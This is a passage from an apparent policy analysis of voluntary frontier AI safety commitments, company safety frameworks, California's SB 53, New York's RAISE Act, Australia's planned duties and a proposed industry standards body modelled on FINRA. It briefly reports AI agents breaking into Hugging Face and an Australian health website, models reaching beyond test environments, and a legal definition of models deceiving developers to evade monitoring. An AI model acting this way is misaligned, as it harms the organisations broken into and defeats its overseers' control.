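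This is weak evidence against precision, however. Of all the promises, the one on weights was the one companies had the best reason not to document, and Wang and colleagues point out that some of the companies that made it mostly don't develop models. Precise promises are also easier to fail in a study like this one, because a published paper can show that a company has advanced safety research but not that it has an insider threat programme.

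Secrecy probably explains only part of the low scores on security. Campos's account of Anthropic dropping insider threats from its own security standard in 2025 suggests that companies find this kind of protection hard to provide as well as awkward to describe.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify a goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They argue that vague wording left everyone unsure what the companies had to do. That is a good reason to write more precisely, but it doesn't show that companies would then behave better. The disinformation code of 2022 was detailed, yet it improved reporting more clearly than conduct.

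### Who convened the three texts of 2026

On 29 September 2026, after a meeting at the White House, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its main clauses, which are written in the companies' own voice and end with a statement that they are all "committed to doing this". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump told reporters it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

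The accord changed direction from June, when Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government would examine frontier models before their release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts that order with the accord's lighter approach, which leaves the checking to the companies and the auditors they choose.

The Paris Call for AI safety and security followed on 9 November. President Emmanuel Macron convened about 50 participants, some by video, including heads of government, company executives, researchers and civil society groups. The published text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), opens with a shared interest in AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), which relies on a Canadian government statement,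 lists six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups as signatories. The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and the civil society groups include SaferAI.

The Dumfries House Principles began with a meeting King Charles III held in September at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity concerned with transatlantic relations, then ran confidential discussions. It published ten principles on 4 December, the day the King received company executives at Buckingham Palace. According to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), the aim was not to prescribe a system of regulation.

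Accounts of the launch differ on how far the companies committed themselves. LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* reports that they agreed to the principles. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), citing the BBC and the Press Association, adds that companies helped draft the text but none formally signed it. Royal sources pointed to the companies' role in the drafting and their presence at the reception as signs of voluntary support. The companies most likely agreed without signing, which is consistent with both accounts, but the evidence for this is secondhand.

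### Actor, action, deadline, evidence and consequence

The features that made the opening section's invented clause more precise, together with the consequences of a breach, help to compare the three texts.

| | White House accord | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Companies that train and deploy frontier models | Developers, governments and others, with some separate duties | AI developers and, in places, governments |
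| Action | Set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside audit and a board committee | Disclose known risks, help outsiders evaluate models, provide ways to interrupt them | Make AI safe, honest and transparent, and leave grave decisions to people |
| Deadline | None at signing; dates set on 3 December | None announced | None |
| Evidence | Reports to a committee of the company's own board | Non-sensitive evaluation results in a public repository | No reporting requirement |
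| Consequence | No penalty | No penalties announced | No enforcement |

The accord gained deadlines at a meeting on 3 December, about nine weeks after the companies signed it. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report in The Standard, gives the dates from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will only "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by that date.

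Before that meeting, a company could have put off hiring an auditor for years without clearly breaking its commitment. The change shows that a voluntary text can become more precise without a law, at least on procedure. How safe a model must be is a harder question, and a more precise answer would have to come from the internal standards or from the companies' promise to meet regularly and agree on best practices. A planned industry body might take over that work.

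Under the accord, an outside auditor assesses only whether a company's controls "are operating as intended". A company might intend to check one in every thousand actions its AI agents take. If it does so reliably, the control is operating as intended, even if the agents could break into another company's computers between checks. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no common testing method and no government-appointed auditor, so companies can choose both the method and the auditor.

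One clause comes closer to a promise about results. The companies are to have controls that ensure their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Infosecurity Magazine links this wording to incidents disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in which models reached beyond their test environments. An outsider could easily recognise another such incident, but the company could reply that it had the robust controls it promised and that even robust controls sometimes fail.

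The Paris Call would give outsiders more usable evidence. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in standard formats and collect them in a shared public repository. Evaluations would focus particularly on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and developers would make it easier for qualified independent experts to examine their models. If this happened, a researcher could compare companies without the long document search that Wang and colleagues had to do. Governments also took on tasks such as providing confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarifying who is responsible for large-scale harm across borders.

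However, many of these tasks depend on institutions that someone still has to set up. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or sanctions. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text lacks enforcement power. The criticism is fair if the signatories stop here, but if they build the repository, companies that submit nothing will at least be easy to identify.

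The Dumfries principles are the least precise. One is that "technical power confers no right to govern", which companies are unlikely to dispute publicly. A more demanding one is that decisions to kill or convict someone, or to deny them care or liberty, must remain real human decisions. A hospital could still reasonably ask how long a doctor has to study an AI recommendation before the decision counts as the doctor's own. The text also calls for international agreement on red lines for bioweapons, AI that replicates itself and attacks on critical systems, but leaves governments to define those lines.

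John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles and told IT-Online that engineers now had to put them into practice. For him that meant making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning. Safety rules differ from principles mainly in specifying such details.

### The convenor seems to matter more than the wording

In the model of a signing firm, companies are more reluctant to sign a more precise text if breaking it has consequences. The three texts don't show this pattern. The accord has the most definite actions, yet Google, Meta and xAI signed it, and none of them is among the signatories A Haber listed for the looser Paris Call. The Dumfries principles apparently collected no signatures.

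The most likely reason is who was asking. A company that declined the US president's invitation could expect a less friendly administration, which in the model adds to the benefit of signing, *B*. Macron and King Charles had less to offer American companies or threaten them with. The content may have mattered too. A report to its own board is easier for a company to accept than a public record of its test results, so the Paris Call may have looked more demanding despite its looser wording.

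Meta refused to sign the EU's code, but in the United States it promised to let an independent outsider assess its controls, so it can't object to every form of outside scrutiny. The code's legal consequences probably explain part of the difference. The terms also differ, since the code requires outsiders to evaluate models before release, while the accord allows an auditor to check only how a company's controls are working.

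Companies at the Dumfries talks could speak in confidence to an organisation that was not a regulator, which is one of the advantages Tallberg attributes to a good chair. The King's standing helped bring rivals together twice in three months. They didn't agree to a definite obligation, but this is hardly a failure of chairing, since nobody had asked the group for one.

### Broken promises and deception law

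Even without a law on AI safety, a company in the United States can get into legal trouble for breaking a public promise, because the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC typically has to show that the company made a claim that was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and was important enough to affect their choices.

The FTC's heaviest penalties usually come when a company breaks an earlier order. A first case often ends in an order that requires the company to stop the deception and accept years of supervision. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of breaking privacy promises to its users, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. An AI company that broke a safety promise for the first time might pay little or nothing, but the resulting order could make part of that promise legally binding.

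The accord gives the FTC some basis for acting against false claims. The signatories state that their controls and audits will give customers and the public confidence in the technology, so they could not easily argue that they were speaking only to the government. Suppose a company announces on 31 December that it has hired an independent auditor, but the company owns the auditor. The announcement is false, and a bank choosing an AI supplier might well have relied on it. The FTC would find it much harder to prove that the company's controls were not "robust", because the accord gives no measure of robustness.

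The 2023 promises would be harder to use because the companies said only that they intended to follow them. A company can sincerely intend to protect its model weights and still do it badly. The Dumfries principles offer even less, because a company that signed nothing has made few claims that could be false.

In the model, deception law raises the loss from a breach, *L*, above zero, mainly for promises specific enough to test. The dates agreed in December may therefore have slightly increased the companies' legal risk, even though the accord remains voluntary.

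The FTC might not bring such a case. Trump believes AI companies should police themselves, which may make the agency less willing to treat voluntary safety promises as enforceable.

### The case for voluntary texts and the case against

Speed is the most obvious advantage. The Dumfries talks produced a text in about three months, whereas JTC 21 needed more than three years to get one harmonised standard recognised, though ten general principles are far easier to write than a standard that auditors can apply. The accord is a better example, since its signatories moved from a general promise to dated steps in about nine weeks.

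Wang and colleagues accept that voluntary commitments also let companies try different ways of meeting them, pursue aims other than reducing legal risk, and use one approach in several countries. Trying different methods is useful where nobody yet knows the best one, as with audits of AI agents. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

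Supporters can also treat a voluntary text as a first draft of a law. The accord's signatories acknowledge that it may eventually make sense to "codify these steps into laws or regulations". The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes for a global agreement that leaders would ratify at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. But a voluntary trial period helps legislators only if they learn what worked. The accord's reports go to company boards, so Congress could codify the four layers without knowing whether they had prevented anything. The Paris Call's public repository would be more useful for this purpose, but it does not exist.

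Critics can point to the scores for 2023. Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise can make a company seem to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. If legislators believe this, a weak promise could delay a law that would have done more. This is hard to show because nobody knows which laws would otherwise have passed. But companies that oppose regulation have an interest in showing that it is unnecessary, and Trump presented the accord as a way for the industry to police itself.

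Some promises are also hard for a willing company to keep alone. A watermark on AI-generated images does little good unless other companies' websites and apps can read it. A company that delays a model to fix a safety problem may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. The accord does little about this second problem. Its signatories declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which makes each company answerable for its own conduct but gives it no assurance about the others. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had argued for the same principle at Dumfries House and, according to Freedom Bunker, preferred it to a coordinated pause.

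Voluntary promises can outlast the government that obtained them, as the 2023 commitments formally did when Biden's executive order on AI was rescinded. But the White House had created no mechanism to monitor them, so the companies did not have to do anything to keep them in place. The accord adds dates but has a similar weakness. If a journalist asked each of the six companies in January 2027 to name its external auditor, a company could decline without breaking any of the four promises.

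## The Seoul safety commitments and the laws that followed

A company's promise to publish a document by a fixed date is much easier to check than a promise to report to its own board. On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Four more companies joined later. Most of the signatories published something. By the end of 2025, California and New York had passed laws that require large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

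### One dated promise among looser ones

Four major developers agreed at the earlier Bletchley summit in 2023 to let outsiders test their models before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Almost six months later, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI safety institute the agreed access.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the Seoul text, which repeats much of what companies had promised the White House in 2023. The text's new promises are about frameworks, and some are much easier for an outsider to check than others.

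| | Publishing a framework | Setting thresholds | Halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Publish a "safety framework focused on severe risks" | Set out the point at which severe risks would be "intolerable" | Don't develop or deploy a model if nothing can keep its risks below the thresholds |
| Deadline | The summit in France | None of its own | None |
| Who can tell if a company kept it | Anyone who looks for the document | Outsiders, if the threshold is measurable | Mainly the company, which assesses the remaining risk |

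According to a note at the end of the text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. But companies can define their thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or other factors. This allows thresholds that a laboratory could test, such as "the model can guide a beginner through making a known nerve agent", but also ones that nobody could test, such as "the model unacceptably raises the risk of mass casualties".

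The promise to halt is the most demanding and the hardest to check. It applies only "in the extreme", and a company that sets its thresholds high enough will never have to stop. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, but promised to explain publicly what they changed and why. Outsiders can check this promise too, by seeing whether a company has published an explanation.

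### Who published and who did not

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists the companies' documents in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It puts IBM and Samsung in a separate group because IBM only summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung's framework concerns AI on devices.

| | Original 16 signatories | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
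| Published something else | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, Minimax |

By this count, 12 of the 20 signatories kept the promise, or 14 if IBM and Samsung qualify. But some would have had a framework anyway. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released detailed policies before Seoul. Of the other 13 original signatories, seven later published a framework.

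The promise probably influenced those seven, because several of the frameworks came out just before the French summit opened on 10 February 2025. xAI had only a draft by then and published its final version in August. Nvidia was missing from an earlier copy of METR's list, but METR (2025) included it in March. Nvidia may have had little time, since the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that new signatories joined the official list only on 7 February.

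The count was still 12 frameworks in December 2025, when METR updated *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until 3 June 2026, found that Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) had still not published a framework.

A company that missed the deadline could argue that it had no frontier AI to write about, since the definition covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. This is a weak excuse for a company that had signed a text about frontier models, and smaller developers such as Cohere and Naver published frameworks anyway. Mistral may have a framework that the public can't see, because it signed the EU's AI code, under which companies with the most capable models give their frameworks to the AI Office.

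Three of the six companies without a framework are Chinese. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that Chinese rules already require many providers to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Those rules mostly concern content and security, so they don't replace a plan for catastrophic risks. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called Z.ai's deference to government guidance "complete passivity".

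*New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a press release in Journal of Cyber Policy, gave a less favourable count than METR's. It announced, nine days after the deadline, that most of the original signatories had not fully kept their promise. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, counted Meta among them even though Meta had published a framework. The two counts are compatible because METR recorded whether a document existed, while the Midas Project compared its content with what the company had promised. In an online discussion, *Two more disclaimers from both policies that worry me*, the group's director questioned whether a policy fulfils a commitment if the company can abandon it when rivals do worse.

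### What the frameworks contain

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed answer in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored all 12 frameworks on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

These scores are low partly because the benchmark is high. Nuclear operators have had decades to develop their practices, and Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as aspirational. It is fairer to compare each company with what other AI companies have already promised. A company that copied the best-scoring provision on every criterion would get 54 per cent, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues all worked at SaferAI, which helped to write the framework of G42, the company that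 came third with 24 per cent, but they disclose this connection and publish their reasons for every score.

The results on thresholds and halting are the most relevant to the Seoul text. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining, in terms that outsiders could verify, how much risk it would accept. Companies used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without specifying what would count as either. The frameworks were better on procedure, with ten of the 12 companies scoring at least 50 per cent for describing how they decide whether to develop or release a model. But most used discretionary wording about pausing, and the final decision usually lay with executives. OpenAI's framework, for example, leaves all final decisions to its leadership, including whether to accept the remaining risk.

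The signatories therefore kept the most precise promise more fully than the looser ones. Comparing these promises has an advantage over comparing different texts, because the companies and the lack of legal backing were the same throughout, but it still can't isolate the effect of precision. Publishing a framework requires little of a company that chooses what goes into it, whereas a measurable threshold could force the company to delay a valuable product. In the model of a signing firm, the difference may therefore reflect the cost of complying, *c*, as well as the chance of proving a breach, *p*.

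In mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on their frameworks. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B−. xAI had published a framework but got a D, only one step above Z.ai and Alibaba, which had not published one. The experts gave those two some credit for having safety teams and signing safety commitments.

### Google DeepMind and xAI change their texts

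A framework belongs to the company that wrote it, so the company can weaken it without asking anyone. Two companies changed their frameworks during the study, so Stelling and colleagues could compare the old and new versions.

One of Google DeepMind's thresholds concerned AI that speeds up AI research. An earlier version of its framework gave the example of doubling the 2020 to 2024 rate of progress. The next version referred only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates", which is much harder to measure. The new version also allowed the company to justify releasing a model by comparing the added risk with that from competitors' models, and it no longer named the internal councils responsible for oversight.

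xAI's draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, whose results on tests of hacking skill exceeded the thresholds in the draft. The final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds. The company had also replaced a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that it "may" do so. The order of events looks bad for xAI, although a company may reasonably change a draft and its internal practice may not have changed.

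Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. If the companies gave none, Google DeepMind broke the Seoul promise to explain revisions publicly. That breach would be easier to show than any breach involving intolerable risk. xAI could argue that its first text was only a draft. Neither company faced a penalty.

### Anthropic gives up its pledge to pause

Anthropic's framework had the highest score, so the company's decision to weaken it attracted more attention. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy set capability levels and the safeguards each required, and committed the company to pause if it could not keep risk acceptable. Anthropic released a new version on 24 February 2026 that dropped this commitment (Anthropic, 2026).

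Anthropic told Business Insider that it had acted because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, as Firstpost reported. The argument is that if one company pauses while its rivals carry on, the pause achieves little and the most cautious developer falls behind. The old pledge was weaker than it appeared, because an earlier version of the policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

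In its place, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on a roadmap for safety work and on risk reports, with rules for outside reviews of them. Outsiders might learn more about the company's models than under the old system, but they can no longer point to a rule that would have stopped a release.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that Anthropic was abandoning hard commitments and would now rely on arguments it found reasonable. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute thought the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pledges to pause.

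The critics are right that a pledge to pause is worth little if the company drops it under competitive pressure, because that is when outsiders needed it. Still, Anthropic's reasoning about competition is plausible, and the company published it at length, as the Seoul text requires. Openly withdrawing a promise is also better than leaving it in place with no intention of honouring it. The change is harder to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks remain above the thresholds, because that promise has no exception for what competitors do.

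The changelog in a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July 2026. Some may be minor, but anyone who wants to hold the company to its policy first has to find out which version applied on a given day.

### How California and New York made frameworks compulsory

California was the first US state to give these documents legal force. Its Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The framework must cover how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with weapons or evading human control, and what precautions it takes when a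 model crosses a threshold.

New York's governor signed a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in December 2025. Developers must describe "in detail" how they evaluate and reduce catastrophic risks, and then implement what they have described. Mondaq reported in April 2026 that the final version would take effect on 1 January 2027.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
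|---|---|---|
| Must publish a framework | Yes | Yes |
| Must follow its own framework | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who enforces the law | State Attorney General | State Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

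Both laws make the company's own document enforceable, but not the Seoul text. This is an unusual way to divide the work of writing a rule. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the legislature supplies the obligation and gives the Attorney General the power to enforce it, while the company decides how precise the rule is.

This gives companies a reason to write vaguely. A developer covered by the law must have a framework, so the benefit of signing, *B*, no longer matters. But it can still choose its own wording, and vague wording lowers the expected penalty for a breach.

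xAI's change from a firm commitment to "may notify" shows how little wording this takes. If the company had kept the earlier wording and then failed to notify law enforcement, the Attorney General would have had a fairly clear case. Under the later wording, silence is compatible with the framework. The change came a month before SB 53 became law, so xAI could have had the law in mind, but there is no direct evidence of this.

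Even a firm promise can be hard to enforce if it has no date. Meta's framework, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, commits the company to publishing a specification of how it intends each of its frontier models to behave. In June 2026 the institute could not find a detailed specification for Meta's Muse Spark. Meta could answer that its promise had no deadline. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

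A company can also keep its more ambitious promises outside the document that the law enforces. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which includes its procedures for reporting incidents under the Californian and European rules. Stelling and colleagues assessed the Responsible Scaling Policy instead because they considered it more comprehensive. Anthropic removed the pledge to pause from that policy two months after publishing the framework, which may not have changed the document that California enforces. SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so promises outside the official framework could still matter, but only if they turned out to be misleading.

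The penalties are small by European standards. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, a $1 million penalty is 0.005 per cent of revenue, while the AI Act allows up to 3 per cent. A public finding that a company had ignored its own safety rules might hurt it more than the penalty.

### What the laws add to the voluntary promise

Despite these weaknesses, the state laws go further than the Seoul text. SB 53 turns the Seoul promise to explain revisions into a legal duty by requiring a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company may still weaken its framework, but it could face a financial penalty if it doesn't disclose the change.

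The laws also apply to companies that never signed anything, and the legislators wrote the rules on reporting incidents themselves. Future of Life Institute sets out four kinds of critical safety incident under the two laws:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
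- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

These definitions leave companies much less discretion than a framework does. They matter particularly for OpenAI, which, according to the institute, had no written requirement of its own to notify any outside body.

But the definitions are narrow enough that a serious attack on another company could fall outside the law if it didn't cause the kinds of harm they cover. When AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no deaths or injuries were reported. The break-in would therefore probably count only under the last definition, and only if the agents had used deception against OpenAI's own controls. The law also excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, which could lead to a dispute over the purpose of OpenAI's test.

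Companies seem to have responded to the approaching laws mainly by writing more. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that these still sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. The platforms that signed the disinformation code behaved somewhat similarly as audits approached, cutting promises they might otherwise have had to keep. However, competition explains the AI companies' weaker pledges to pause at least as well as the approaching laws do, and neither state requires such a pledge.

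The state laws could also disappear. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Zhang and colleagues write that an executive order generally can't override such laws without an act of Congress. If Congress did override them without a replacement, American companies would still have their frameworks, but a broken promise would again be mostly a matter for deception law.

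### Australia's plan after an OpenAI incident

Australia announced a broader scheme on 10 November 2026. According to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the government intends to legislate six duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country. They would have to:

- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment;
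- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties, with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute. The duty to allow independent evaluation would go further than California's law, which requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors but does not require them to use any. It would also settle in law whether outside testing is compulsory, which the EU's AI Act left unclear.

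The plan followed an incident in which an OpenAI agent infiltrated an Australian government health website, including a portal for Medicare statistics. The government called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate. It accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the case on the day it announced the six duties. One was to consider compulsory reporting of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving AI agents.

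The government moved quickly, making its announcement 29 days after a parliamentary committee sent the prime minister its early advice on 12 October. The announcement covered six of the committee's recommendations, but the government has not yet defined a frontier AI company, a serious risk or a reportable incident. It has also promised "significant penalties" without giving an amount. It will consult on these points, so companies will have another chance to influence them.

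One open question is whether the government can use a company's own incident report against it. The committee recommended limiting this for information that companies disclose voluntarily, to encourage them to report early. A company that isn't sure whether an event counts as an incident may stay silent if it has no protection, but too much protection could lead a company to report a serious failure mainly to avoid punishment. The government has agreed to explore such protections but did not include them among the six duties.

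### Why legislatures took the binding step

The Seoul signatories could not bind companies that didn't sign, and they had no regulator to enforce their promises. A legislature could bind those companies and have the rules enforced. Because it didn't need companies' consent, it could also set demanding requirements without losing signatories. Yoshua Bengio told Computer Weekly in May 2024 that the new commitments would need formal regulation behind them.

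The voluntary work still shaped what the legislatures wrote. thezvi criticizes Anthropic's retreat but credits its original policy with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks and with providing an idea that California and New York put into law. The dates fit this account. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, the Seoul text spread the practice to more companies, and SB 53 followed two years after Anthropic's policy. By then, the best-known American developers had all published a framework or at least a draft, so they already knew how to produce what the law required, which probably made it easier to pass.

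The summit may not have been necessary. Three leading companies had frameworks before it, and California legislators could have copied those. Seoul's main contribution was probably to show that companies such as Meta, Amazon and Microsoft could produce frameworks too. This weakened any argument that requiring frameworks was impractical, but it also made it easy for legislators to settle for what companies were already doing.

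California and New York did not decide how much risk is acceptable, which is the question companies' own frameworks handle worst. A legislature has the authority to decide it, but a standards body might be better at keeping a technical threshold up to date. SB 53 gives standards some role by requiring a developer's framework to describe how it incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. A detailed standard could therefore gain legal weight in California once a company commits to it in its framework, though the company can describe some other approach instead. SB 813, a separate Californian bill, proposed a larger role for private standards bodies.

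## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI and the FINRA model

California's law requires developers to describe how they use the industry's best practices, but someone has to write those practices down. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google want to do so through a new body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers. Congress gave FINRA the power to put brokers out of business, and a public regulator supervises it. As currently planned, SAFA would have neither that power nor a public supervisor.

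### What the three companies are planning

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US body to test the most capable models before their release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have held working-group meetings since July, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported the talks in September, and OpenAI confirmed them on 15 September, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. Claims that the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) has already launched remain unconfirmed.

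A Chinese summary of that article, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives the most detail. SAFA would:

- support outside testing of models before release;
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- specify how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made;
- set qualifications for independent auditors.

The mandate is fairly specific and addresses real gaps. For example, the White House accord lets each company choose its own auditor but does not define what makes an auditor competent.

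The working group had not decided whether SAFA would also test models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some members of the group doubt it has the resources for the job. If SAFA only writes standards, it will have to rely on others to find out whether anyone follows them.

The group has also discussed candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. 李 names Sriram Krishnan, a former Trump adviser on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; and the investor David Friedberg. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The companies have approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局*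 (2026). 李 cautions that some people on the list had received no formal approach and might no longer be under consideration.

### How the plan lost its public supervisor

The original proposal was closer to the FINRA model. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis called for a body under federal oversight, funded mostly by industry. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body would decide which models counted as frontier, update its tests perhaps every quarter, and eventually keep some of them secret so companies could not train for them. If the danger seemed serious enough, it could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

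The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea within a day, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with statutory power to block unsafe models.

The companies had another reason besides safety to want a regulator. In June, an export-control order had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes two and a half weeks of negotiation over their release, with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI then agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to avoid similar treatment. A company may prefer even strict rules to orders it can't predict.

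The White House took up the idea and drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled. 李 attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both explanations could be true. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

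The companies kept the part of Hassabis's plan that they could carry out alone. But without federal backing, SAFA cannot make its tests compulsory, even if they prove reliable.

### How FINRA binds stockbrokers

FINRA took its present form in 2007, but its legal basis goes back to 1938, when Congress allowed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to register private associations of brokers. Joining was optional at first, but brokers had a strong reason to join because an association could forbid its members to offer outsiders the trade discounts they offered one another. Congress made membership compulsory for most brokers in 1983. The Securities Exchange Act now bars a firm from dealing in securities with the public unless it belongs to a registered association, which for ordinary brokers means FINRA. The Act makes a narrow exception for firms that trade only on an exchange they have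 joined.

FINRA writes detailed rules for brokers, including how they advertise and which investments they may recommend. It must file each proposed rule change with the SEC, which invites public comment and must approve most changes before they take effect. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules itself.

FINRA's examiners visit firms and inspect their records. FINRA cannot issue subpoenas, but it rarely needs to, because a broker who refuses to hand over documents or answer questions can lose the right to work in the industry. FINRA can also fine, suspend or expel firms. A firm that loses its case can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

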